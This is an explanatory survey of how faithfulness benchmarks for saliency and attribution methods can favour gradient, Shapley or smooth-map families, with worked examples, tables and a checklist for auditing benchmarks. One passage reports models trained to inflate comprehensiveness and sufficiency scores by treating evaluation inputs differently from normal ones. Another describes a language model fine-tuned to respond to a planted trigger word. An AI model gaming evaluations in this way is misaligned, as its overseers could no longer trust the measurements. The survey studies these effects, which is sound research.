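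The general theorem describes a user who has to choose between two possible behaviours of the model close to $x$, such as rising and falling, after seeing only the attribution map. Specificity is the probability that the user correctly keeps the first hypothesis, in the worst case over all models that behave that way. Sensitivity is the worst-case probability of correctly switching to the second. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its scores,

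$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignores the map and tosses a coin achieves equality.

The theorem requires some of the reference distribution to lie outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about, as an all-black image normally does. It also requires the class of possible models to be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near $x$ with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, a condition that ReLU networks of moderate size meet. The proof fixes the model near $x$ and changes it farther away until the feature gets any chosen score, which shows that every local behaviour is compatible with every score.

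This failure occurs in the neighbourhood of interest, whereas the no free lunch theorem of Han and colleagues guarantees only a failure somewhere. The result is still a worst-case one, meaning that no rule works for every model in the class, not that SHAP is right half the time in practice. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy completeness and linearity, but these requirements don't determine how the model behaves near $x$.

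Bilodeau and colleagues also state that in a small enough neighbourhood the gradient can show perfectly whether the output is sensitive to a feature. The proposition omits a condition it needs. For any fixed neighbourhood, however small, some model is flat at $x$ and rises steeply just before the edge. Its gradient at $x$ is zero, the same as a constant model's. A limit on curvature would rule out such models, but it wouldn't necessarily make the complete methods work, since $A$ and $B$ are both smooth.

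To show that failures aren't confined to contrived models, they consider $f(x) = ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the references average zero and the average of $X^n$ is between ½ and 1, a complete and linear method's score has the opposite sign to the derivative for between 25% and 50% of the models. (The proposition doesn't mention the zero average, but it is needed. With $n = 2$ and a single reference of 0.8, the signs differ for only about 2% of models.)

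### How small is small?

Bilodeau and colleagues then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they asked whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the true answers by moving the feature up and down by up to 10% of its range.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but were no better than guessing on images, where each feature was a single pixel. The results were similar for ranges of movement from 1% to 50%. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the tabular networks had learned simple functions. The defence of gradients is therefore much stronger for small tabular models than for image classifiers, where a change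 that looks tiny to a person may still be too large for the gradient to predict its effect.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) provides related evidence from inside language models. It compares attribution scores for 116 internal features with the effects of *steering*, which pushes the model's activity along one feature's direction. For a linear probe, the weights had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects, compared with −0.05 for SHAP and Integrated Gradients. But both methods did predict the size of the effects, with a correlation of 0.26. The weights are the probe's gradient, so this fits the linear analysis. A contribution $w_i(x_i - b_i)$ changes sign when the feature drops below its reference value, so it poorly predicts the effect of pushing the feature up. When a small non-linear network replaced the linear probe,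 no method reliably predicted the direction of the effects.

### The trouble with the word "faithful"

Most papers claim more than that a method captures local sensitivity. OpenXAI concluded that the plain gradient is among the most faithful methods. Nielsen and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that shows what is truly most important to the model, and they present EvalAttAI, which shifts pixels almost imperceptibly, as a way to increase trust in medical AI. But such small shifts may not tell a doctor whether a skin cancer model relies on the lesion or on a surgeon's pen marks. If the model is already certain, the gradient with respect to the pen marks could be close to zero even though the diagnosis depends on them.

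*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two requirements for faithfulness. The scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within some tolerance, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in this way. Gradients fail the first because people make changes too large for a derivative to predict their effects, and removal methods fail the second because the model wasn't trained on inputs with parts replaced.

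Shanklin and colleagues illustrate how much the intended use matters with credit denial notices, which in the United States must list the principal reasons for a refusal. In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Past delinquency adds 3 on its own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4. If the credit use figure was a clerical error, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

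The plain gradient does better here. If the joint effect is $4hu$, where $h$ and $u$ equal 1 when the problem is present, the derivatives are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, so the notice lists the two factors that the Shapley version left out. But if the penalty applies when *either* factor is bad, the joint effect becomes $4(h + u - hu)$, the derivatives for $h$ and $u$ are zero, and the notice omits the largest penalty. Shanklin and colleagues use a case like this to argue that the effects of changing one factor at a time can't be the general rule either.

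They conclude that the word "faithfulness" doesn't fully specify what an explanation claims about the model, and that the rest depends on the setting. For a denial notice, they argue for comparing the applicant with someone close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the lender denied the application instead of approving it. Adding small noise to the applicant's own record doesn't make that comparison.

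### A criterion for metric bias

Both positions can be right, because the defence of the gradient is about what a test measures and the objection is about what people infer from it. A family of methods has a legitimate advantage on a metric if two conditions hold:

1. The test changes inputs in the way that the reported conclusion is about.
2. The winning maps score higher because they predict the effects of those changes better, and not because of their scale, sign convention, texture or some other property that carries no information about those effects.

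The metric is biased for a given use if it perturbs inputs in ways that don't fit the conclusion being drawn, or if saliency maps score well for irrelevant reasons. Narrowing the conclusion solves the first problem, but the second requires fixing the test.

Shanklin and colleagues similarly separate the choice of what to measure from errors in measuring it. They attribute most of the disagreement among faithfulness metrics to that choice, so looking for the most accurate metric won't resolve it.

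Small-noise tests such as PGI do well on this criterion, because the gradient scores well by predicting which features the noise will affect most, and the scale of a map doesn't matter. This advantage is legitimate evidence of which features a prediction is most sensitive to when they move by about a tenth of their range, but it becomes a bias when used to conclude that gradients are the most faithful explanations.

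In a linear model, deletion with zero replacement favours gradient-times-input and related methods over the plain gradient. The comparison is fair where zero means absence, as in a word count. In a photograph, zero may mean black, so a map that correctly highlights a black cat gets no credit. Image deletion also violates the second condition, since randomly scattered pixels scored better than random blobs in the control by Muzellec and colleagues.

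EvalAttAI, which adds the map itself to the image, is biased whatever we conclude from it. Take the linear model $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2 - 2x_3$ at $(0.2, 2, 1)$ again, and choose each map's sign so that adding it lowers the output. Adding a tenth of the gradient lowers the output by 1.4, and adding a tenth of gradient-times-input lowers it by 0.78. If we multiply every score in the second map by three, it lowers the output by 2.34 and scores higher than the gradient, although it contains the same information as before. Each map also produces its own perturbation, so the metric doesn't compare the methods on the same changes to the image.

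Rescaling all the maps to the same length and aligning their signs would fix much of this. The gradient then lowers the output by 3.74 per unit of length, and gradient-times-input lowers it by 2.70. The corrected test would validly measure how well a map works as an adversarial attack.

### Tests that favour other methods

Some metrics favour maps other than gradients. The table lists the family that each metric favours, by proof or in experiments. The entries for infidelity come from Yeh and colleagues, and those for occlusion and SHAP apply after multiplying the best map by the input.

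| Metric | What the test does | Favoured family |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | Replaces the whole input with the reference at once | Integrated Gradients, exact Shapley values, DeepLIFT |
| Infidelity, tiny changes | Changes one feature slightly | Plain gradient |
| Infidelity, single zeros | Sets one feature to zero | Occlusion |
| Infidelity, Shapley weighting | Sets random groups of features to zero | SHAP |
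| PGI | Adds small noise to the top features | Plain gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME with the same noise |
| Deletion on a linear model | Sets the top features to zero | Gradient-times-input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, RISE |
| Flip rate for the top word | Deletes one word | Occlusion |
| Insertion | Restores the top pixels to a blurred image | Smooth maps, such as RISE and Grad-CAM |
| Pointing game | Checks whether the top pixel is inside a hand-drawn outline | Smooth maps, such as Grad-CAM |
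| ROAR | Blanks the top pixels and retrains the model | Maps that mark solid blocks |
| EvalAttAI | Adds the map to the image | Gradient of the loss |

As Sarpong and Commey point out, methods that satisfy completeness pass a completeness check trivially. The check is also a weak test of whether the credit goes to the right pixels. If the output falls by 0.9 between the input and the reference, a map that gives 0.9 to one irrelevant pixel and zero to every other pixel passes.

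Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, got each of three methods to score best in turn on a BERT model that classifies film reviews. Leave-one-out, the text version of occlusion, scores a word by deleting it. Marg averages over plausible substitutes predicted by BERT, and HEDGE scores a phrase after replacing the other words with padding. The table gives AOPC (higher is better) before the slash and an area under the curve after it. A lower area is better when the test alters important words, and a higher area is better when it pads unimportant ones.

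| Method | Delete important words | Substitute important words | Pad unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 / 0.526 | 0.378 / 0.666 | 0.935 / 0.896 |
| Marg | 0.477 / 0.588 | 0.391 / 0.617 | 0.928 / 0.874 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 / 0.638 | 0.324 / 0.702 | 0.978 / 0.984 |

The top-scoring method was the same under both scoring formulas but changed every time the modification did. Ju and colleagues argue that a perturbation metric is itself an attribution method. If AOPC deletes a single word, it computes that word's leave-one-out score. On this view, the test measures how similar the evaluated method is to the one built into the metric, and they recommend against using it to compare methods.

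Calling the metric biased goes too far. If we want to know what happens when we delete words, an attribution method should agree with a direct measurement of deletion. The objection does hold against anyone who uses the result to answer a different question.

Resembling a metric doesn't guarantee a good score on it either. *Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021) proposes a method that blanks out large regions of an image and then divides the important ones into smaller regions. It had the best insertion score of nine methods on COCO photographs, 0.68 against 0.62 for the plain gradient. Cooper and colleagues say they expected this because their method perturbs the input in much the same way as the metric. But the method resembles deletion at least as closely, and on that metric, where lower is better, it came seventh with 0.43, while the plain gradient came last with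 0.46. Grad-CAM perturbs nothing and scored 0.67 on insertion, so smoothness probably helps explain the high insertion scores.

Smoothness matters even more in the pointing game, which uses only the highest pixel, so one noisy pixel in the background can make a speckled map miss. On COCO, Grad-CAM's top pixel was on the right object in 57.3% of cases, compared with 35.0% for the plain gradient.

### When the metric becomes the objective

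If a metric really measures the quality of an explanation, we could skip the attribution methods and search for the map with the highest score. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, call a metric *solved* when no other map can score higher on the same input. Occlusion already solves two metrics for text. One is the rank correlation between each word's score and the effect of deleting it, which is perfect because occlusion's scores *are* those effects. The other is how often deleting the top word flips the prediction. (This needs a model with two classes. With more, the deletion that lowers a class's probability most may not be the one that flips the answer.)

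Zhou and Shah then tried to maximise comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. A sentence of 19 words, the average length in their data, has about $10^{17}$ possible rankings, too many to check. But the score is a sum over steps, so partial rankings can be scored too. Their beam search fills the ranking one place at a time from the top, trying every remaining word and keeping the 100 best partial rankings. It took 4.4 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME.

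They also tested the methods on reviews with randomised labels, planting sentences such as "I like this movie" so that only the planted text predicted the label. The last column shows the rank of the lowest-ranked planted word as a share of the text's length.

| Method | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency (higher is better) | Planted words found at the top (higher is better) | Depth of the last planted word (lower is better) |
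|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.720 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.481 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Plain gradient | 0.218 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Random | 0.006 | 0.25 | 0.89 |

The plain gradient gets only 30% of the removal score that the search achieves, the lowest of any real method. Yet it finds about as many planted words as the best methods and is clearly the best at not ranking any of them very low. These results aren't conclusive, because a model could decide from one word of the planted sentence, and a map that ignored the others would then be correct. They do show that a method can get a low removal score and still locate the evidence.

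The usual worry about optimising a metric is that it stops being a good measure once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). Zhou and Shah found little sign of this. Their search also needed the fewest deletions to flip a prediction, 25.2% of the words compared with 28.1% for LIME, and it kept its lead after they added noise to the rankings. But those checks also delete words, so they can't reveal a flaw that all deletion tests share.

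The evidence from images is less reassuring. The optimised maps in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* kept about 79% to 82% of their insertion score with the channels behind the original prediction switched off, so the restored pixels were producing the right answer largely through other channels. An optimiser probably has many more ways to achieve this in a photograph with tens of thousands of pixels than in a review with a few dozen words.

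Optimising the model instead of the saliency map can raise faithfulness scores. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly increased comprehensiveness and sufficiency without changing a model's predictions or explanations on ordinary text. This works because an extracted explanation and the text left after removing it look different from each other and from normal inputs, so a model can respond to each differently without changing its normal behaviour.

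*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) points out that a score that tracks quality among existing systems may stop doing so once researchers build new systems mainly to raise it. *Learn to Rank* (2026) already trains an attribution method directly on smoothed versions of deletion and insertion, much as Ra-NEM did with its own masking objective. It presents this as a way to avoid heuristic assumptions about the data or the model, but the metric still contains such assumptions, for example in its choice of a blank reference image.

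Zhou and Shah observe that the process also works in reverse. Any attribution method $d$ can become a metric that scores a map $\phi$ by how close it is to the method's own output:

$$m(x, \phi) = -\,\|\phi - d(x)\|$$

The method $d$ wins by definition, much as the gradient does on OpenXAI's ground-truth metrics for logistic regression.

Once we know a metric's best map, a benchmark can still measure how closely a faster method approximates it. The plain gradient takes one backward pass and the beam search takes seconds, which may matter to someone explaining millions of predictions. On tests with very small changes, the gradient is essentially the best map, so any remaining error reflects the model's curvature rather than the quality of the method.

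We may not need an attribution method to answer a well-defined question. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest querying the model instead. In their example, the model's output can't change faster than its input, and the question is whether a 5% change in ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect such an effect at least 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

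A search can't solve an evaluation that relies on information the explainer doesn't have, such as which words the researchers planted. Zhou and Shah note that such tests cover only the kinds of evidence that researchers can plant. They would prefer to measure whether explanations help people with tasks such as finding a spurious correlation, auditing a model for fairness or making a better decision. However, they cite studies that cast doubt on whether current explanations help with any of these.

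## How can a benchmark be checked for favouring one family of methods?

The simplest check is to add maps that don't depend on the model, such as random numbers or the output of an edge detector, and see whether the metric ranks them last. Researchers have also measured how consistently metrics rank methods, modified deletion tests so that the altered images resemble those the network was trained on, and built models whose correct explanation they know in advance. A benchmark can pass several of these checks and still favour one family. Even when the correct explanation is known, someone has to decide whether it records slopes or contributions, and that choice can favour one family.

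### Consistency from image to image

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) ranked attribution methods separately on each image, then used statistics from psychological testing to measure how well the rankings agreed. They scored five kinds of map on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with one convolutional network: the absolute value of the plain gradient, gradient-times-input, DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values), deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) and a Sobel edge detector.

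Their measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. $\alpha$ is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

The highest $\alpha$ was 0.48, for a test that replaced the 100 highest-ranked pixels with the mean colour, one at a time. Part of that agreement came from the edge detector, which consistently ranked low. Without it, $\alpha$ was 0.37, and using random colours instead of the mean reduced it to 0.13.

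Average scores can still separate methods despite these low values. With two methods and many images, $\alpha = (2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of images on which one of the methods wins. An $\alpha$ of 0.48 corresponds to winning on about 85% of images, and 0.13 to winning on 68%. An average over 10,000 images would easily detect either difference. A low $\alpha$ mainly means that a benchmark average is a poor guide to choosing the best explanation of one particular image.

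The comparison between removal orders is more worrying. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels first, gradient-times-input did best with the mean colour and DeepSHAP did best with random colours. When they removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, which should leave the output high, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition took the top two places with both replacements, followed by DeepSHAP, the plain gradient and gradient-times-input.

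An edge detector, which never uses the network, beat three real saliency methods. Tomsett and colleagues explain that it gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and painting those areas with the mean colour destroys little information. The sign of the scores also affects the result, because the lowest-ranked pixels in a signed map are the ones with the most negative scores, not those closest to zero. Removing these pixels first hurt the prediction more than random removal did on the full test set, but less on the 1,600 images that the network classified less confidently.

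In 2023, Hedström and colleagues proposed MetaQuantus, a framework for identifying reliable metrics. They call the evaluation of metrics the "meta-evaluation problem". But consistent rankings don't rule out a bias towards one family of methods, just as they don't in the tests built on adversarial attacks.

### From one dataset to another

*Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) compared more than a dozen methods on eight image datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Results from one dataset often didn't hold on another. On most metrics, DeepSHAP scored better than DeepLIFT, the method it builds on and which needs less computation, for 60% to 80% of ImageNet images, but on MNIST DeepLIFT scored better for a majority of images on almost every metric. Even the results of the weight-randomisation check depended on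 the dataset. XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image, passed on MNIST but failed on other datasets.

Gevaert and colleagues therefore recommend rerunning the metrics for each use case. Their experiment can't show how much of the variation comes from the images, because the networks also changed, from a small convolutional network on MNIST to a ResNet18 on ImageNet.

A metric can be both consistent and biased, as one of their metrics, *Impact Coverage*, illustrates. It pastes an adversarial patch, a small square designed to change the prediction, onto the image and measures how well the map's top pixels overlap with the patch. It had the highest $\alpha$ values in the study, and smooth maps tended to do best on it. Gevaert and colleagues suspect a bias because the metric rewards maps for covering the whole patch, even though only a few of its pixels may have changed the prediction.

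Gevaert and colleagues also report that the two removal orders give largely redundant information, and suggest running only one to save computing time. That result is not a good reason to drop one of the orders when the purpose is to rank methods, because they calculated their correlations across images, separately for each method, and then averaged them. Two scores can rise and fall together from image to image and still rank the methods differently on average. The result can therefore be consistent with the findings of Tomsett and colleagues and of Nielsen and colleagues that the best methods on deletion can be the worst on insertion.

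### Maps that ignore the model

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues scored nine attribution methods and three dummy maps on 14 metrics, six of which measure faithfulness. The dummy maps were random numbers, the output of a Sobel edge detector and a smooth blob at the centre of the image. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with a third.

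No faithfulness metric ranked all three dummy maps low on every network and dataset. Pixel-by-pixel deletion and small-patch deletion both ranked the random map well on ResNet50. Another metric, which checks whether the output keeps rising as more important features are added, ranked the central blob best on one dataset and worst on another.

The nine methods included SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, but not the plain gradient. Stassin and colleagues observe that gradient-based methods, whose maps have fine-grained patterns, usually beat the others on the two deletion metrics. A random map, which is also scattered, did well on the same metrics, so some of that success may come from texture. They advise using these metrics only to compare methods whose maps look similar.

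Stassin and colleagues also repeated the faithfulness tests with black, white and two kinds of random replacement. For each pair of replacements, they compared the methods' average scores using Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely. The correlation always stayed above 0.85 for patch deletion, but sometimes fell below 0.2 for pixel deletion. Gevaert and colleagues had found much higher correlations between replacements, mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, again by comparing images within each method. Stassin and colleagues' comparison is more relevant to bias because it measures whether the replacement changes the ranking of the methods.

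A good score for a dummy map doesn't prove that the metric is broken, because dummy maps aren't always useless. Objects in photographs tend to be near the centre, so a central blob often covers them, and an edge detector traces their outlines. It is more useful to compare each real method with the dummy that most resembles it. A plain gradient should clearly beat random scatter, and Grad-CAM should clearly beat a central blob.

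Stassin and colleagues also found that the random map did well on the weight-randomisation check, because it changes with each computation. The check can therefore give a good score to an unstable method.

### When the mask reveals the class

Retraining the network on altered images, as ROAR does, makes them familiar to it, but the shape of the removed region can then reveal the class. If an accurate map highlights the whole object, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole in one picture and a car-shaped hole in another. The retrained network can learn to recognise these holes. If it does, its accuracy stays high and the accurate map gets a bad score.

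We can measure this leak by the information that the mask $M$ carries about the class $C$:

$$I(C; M) = H(M) - H(M \mid C)$$

where $H$ is entropy, or uncertainty in bits. If half the images are birds with bird-shaped masks and half are cars with car-shaped masks, then $H(M) = 1$ and $H(M \mid C) = 0$. The mask carries one full bit, which is enough to classify every image without a single original pixel. If the shape of the mask has nothing to do with the class, $I(C; M)$ is zero.

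Rong and colleagues drew attention to this problem in their 2022 paper introducing ROAD. The blended pixels in their metric make the outline of a hole harder to see. But blending also nearly restores isolated pixels, so a low ROAD score for a plain gradient map is ambiguous.

### Deleting one patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, prevent the leak by choosing which pixels to remove without using the map or the class. Their test divides each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches and works as follows:

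1. Fine-tune the network on the training images, after painting one random patch in half of them with the mean colour.
2. Delete each patch of a test image in turn, and record how far the class logit falls.
3. Add up the map's scores within each patch.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 falls, and average it over all test images.

The network was fine-tuned on many images with one missing patch, so the altered test images now resemble its training data. The same network is used to evaluate every attribution method, whereas ROAR trains new networks for each one.

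The table compares three tests on a ResNet-50: this one, ordinary gradual deletion, and single-patch deletion without the fine-tuning. Higher scores are better in every column, and the brackets give the plain gradient's rank among 19 maps.

| Map | Gradual deletion | Single patches, original network | Single patches, fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
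| Integrated Gradients, random references, signed | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Integrated Gradients, random references, absolute | 0.273 | 0.209 | 0.125 |
| Plain gradient, absolute | 0.196 (16th) | 0.183 (10th) | 0.127 (8th) |
| Gradient-times-input, absolute | 0.242 | 0.146 | 0.103 |
| Gradient-times-input, signed | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.070 |

The plain gradient moves up from 16th to 8th as the test becomes gentler, but its correlation of 0.127 is weak. The best map, signed Integrated Gradients, gets only 0.255.

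On a linear network, signed gradient-times-input would have a correlation of 1, as with μFidelity. Here, on a ResNet-50, it gets 0.070, less than the plain gradient. The ResNet-50 is far from linear over changes of this size, so a method that is exact for a linear model can still score poorly.

Earlier studies had found that absolute values work better than signed ones. Hesse and colleagues found the opposite for the stronger methods, although absolute values still helped gradient-times-input. Cancellation could be part of the reason. Suppose one patch contains contributions of +5 and −5 and another contains +1 and +1. Deleting the first patch lowers the output by 0, and deleting the second lowers it by 2. The signed sums match these drops, but the absolute sums are 10 and 2, which puts the patches in the wrong order.

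Hesse and colleagues point instead to how much of the image is missing. When they repeated gradual deletion but recomputed the map after each step, the signed versions of gradient-times-input and Integrated Gradients became the best-scoring maps. Each map was then used to predict the effect of only one small deletion, and they suggest that the sign matters more for small changes and the magnitude for large ones. They tested the plain gradient only in absolute form, so we don't know whether keeping its sign would have helped too.

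The test can't measure how well a method ranks pixels inside a patch, which is where a fine-grained gradient map might be most useful. With 64 patches instead of 16, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close to tell them apart. Deleting one patch at a time also misses evidence that appears in several places.

The fine-tuned network also differs slightly from the original. Hesse and colleagues found that the probabilities the two networks gave the correct class differed by 0.049 on average, well below the 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. Fine-tuning also slightly raised the network's accuracy, so the change to the network seems a smaller problem than with ROAR.

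A single-deletion test can favour some models as well as some methods. BagNet-33, a network that adds up evidence from small image regions, scored 0.797 with its built-in explanation. For such a model, deleting a patch from the image mostly removes that patch's own contribution, which is what the test measures. The score is fair for BagNet, but the test would be harder for a model that relied on combinations of distant regions, however good its explanation.

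### A blank image for each network

Picard and colleagues tried to repair the replacement value itself. Since the usual replacements can add evidence for some class, they designed a separate replacement image for each network. They searched for one that brings the activations in the penultimate layer, $h$, as close to zero as possible:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \big\| h\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\|^2$$

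Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns frequencies back into an image. The search changes only their phases, $\varphi$, and holds their strengths, $r$, at the dataset average, which keeps the image from becoming too unnatural. If the activations reach zero, the final layer receives no information and the logits equal its bias terms.

Picard and colleagues report that this image removes information while staying closer to the training data than the usual replacements do. That result follows partly from how closeness is scored. If the replacement image's activations are zero, its out-of-distribution score is the length of the smallest activation vector in the training set. Partway through a deletion test, the input is a mixture of photograph and replacement, and the search didn't optimise such mixtures.

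The new image could make the test's results easier to interpret, but like any fixed replacement, it would favour methods that use the same image as their reference over the plain gradient, which has no reference.

### Models with planted answers

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, avoid removal. Their benchmark, SMERF, trains networks on 64 × 64 black images that contain some combination of a white letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. The label follows a rule the researchers choose. Under a simple rule, the label is 1 if the large box is present. Under a complex one, the label depends on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter if it isn't. The researchers check accuracy separately for every combination of objects to confirm the network has learned the rule.

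The main score is the share of the map's total value that falls on the relevant objects, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad failed even with the simple rules, while gradient-times-input, Integrated Gradients and LRP usually succeeded. With complex rules, scores fell for every method, and many maps had more weight on irrelevant objects than on relevant ones.

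The black background makes this comparison uneven, so the result is weaker evidence against the plain gradient than it looks. Gradient-times-input and Integrated Gradients with a black reference automatically give black pixels a score of zero, while the plain gradient can be non-zero anywhere. The large box covers only 2.4% of the image, so even small values spread over the background can add up to more than half of the total. Some of those values may also correctly measure sensitivity, as in BlockMNIST.

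Kim and colleagues also replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. All the methods' worst-case scores then fell far below 0.5, even with the simple rules. We would expect this if the black background had been helping, although a busy picture also makes the task harder in other ways.

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) go further and set the network's weights by hand so that it computes a known function exactly. They compare each map with the effect of setting features to a reference value, usually zero. Their experiments include gradient-times-input but not the plain gradient.

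Gradient-times-input necessarily had zero error on a weighted sum of features. Its error was 11.9 on a model in which a feature's zero value carried meaning, because multiplying by the input always gives a zero-valued feature an attribution of zero. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and sampled Shapley values had no error on that model.

The benchmark also revealed a fault in the Captum software library. With Captum's default settings, DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on one task. The error fell to zero when Lee and colleagues explained the logits instead and applied a normalisation step that the library had left out. Similar tests could reveal a reversed sign or a missing multiplication before it distorts a larger benchmark.

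One weakness of handmade networks is that a gradient method's score depends on how someone happened to build the network, as well as on the planted function. For a model that calculates a logical OR, gradient-times-input had an error of 3.287 on the handmade network and only 0.066 on a trained one that gave almost identical outputs. The inputs are always −1 or +1, so two networks can agree on all of them and have very different slopes in between.

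### When the answer key picks the winner

The choice of planted answer can determine the ranking before any method is tested. For the earlier linear model, $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2 - 2x_3$ at $x = (0.2, 2, 1)$, OpenXAI's ground truth would be the weights, $(3, 1, -2)$. XAI-Units would set each feature to zero and record the contributions, $(0.6, 2, -2)$. The table gives each map's mean squared error against both answers.

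| Map | Error if the answer is the weights | Error if the answer is the contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, signed | 0 | 2.25 |
| Gradient-times-input | 2.25 | 0 |

Both answers describe the model correctly, so the benchmark designer's choice between them determines which method is perfect.

Another XAI-Units test shows the same effect in text. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contains a trigger word. In the more reliable of two versions, deleting one token at a time assigned all the credit to the trigger and scored 1.0, while sampled Shapley values scored 0.67 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. The researchers had trained the model's response to depend on whether the trigger is present, and deleting a token tests for exactly that dependence.

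Planted answers are more neutral when they specify only which features matter, not how much. Bastings and colleagues did this by counting how many planted tokens each map ranked at the top. Even then, a test is most convincing when the planted feature has both high local sensitivity and a large removal effect, and the remaining features have neither.

### A procedure for running or reading a benchmark

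The following steps apply to a new benchmark, and most of them also work as questions to ask of a published one:

1. **State the question as a change to the input.** "Which pixels affect the class logit most if we paint them black?" is specific enough to test, but "Which pixels are important?" isn't. Check that the test makes the stated change, and that the maps and the score use the same output and sign convention.
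2. **Include random and dummy maps.** Use scattered random pixels, a smooth random blob, a central blob and an edge detector. If a method doesn't clearly beat the dummy with the most similar texture, its score is weak evidence that it describes the model.
3. **Vary the replacement value.** Try at least a fixed colour, noise and a blur, and give the ranking of the methods under each one. A high correlation between scores across images is no substitute, because the ranking can still change.
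4. **Report both removal orders.** Show the results for removing the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked features first before combining them into a single number such as the symmetric relevance gain. A method that wins in only one order may owe its lead to the texture or sign of its maps.
5. **Repeat the test on another dataset and network.** Alongside the averages, report the share of images on which each method beats its nearest rival. A lead that comes from 55% of the images is much less useful for choosing a single explanation than one that comes from 95%.
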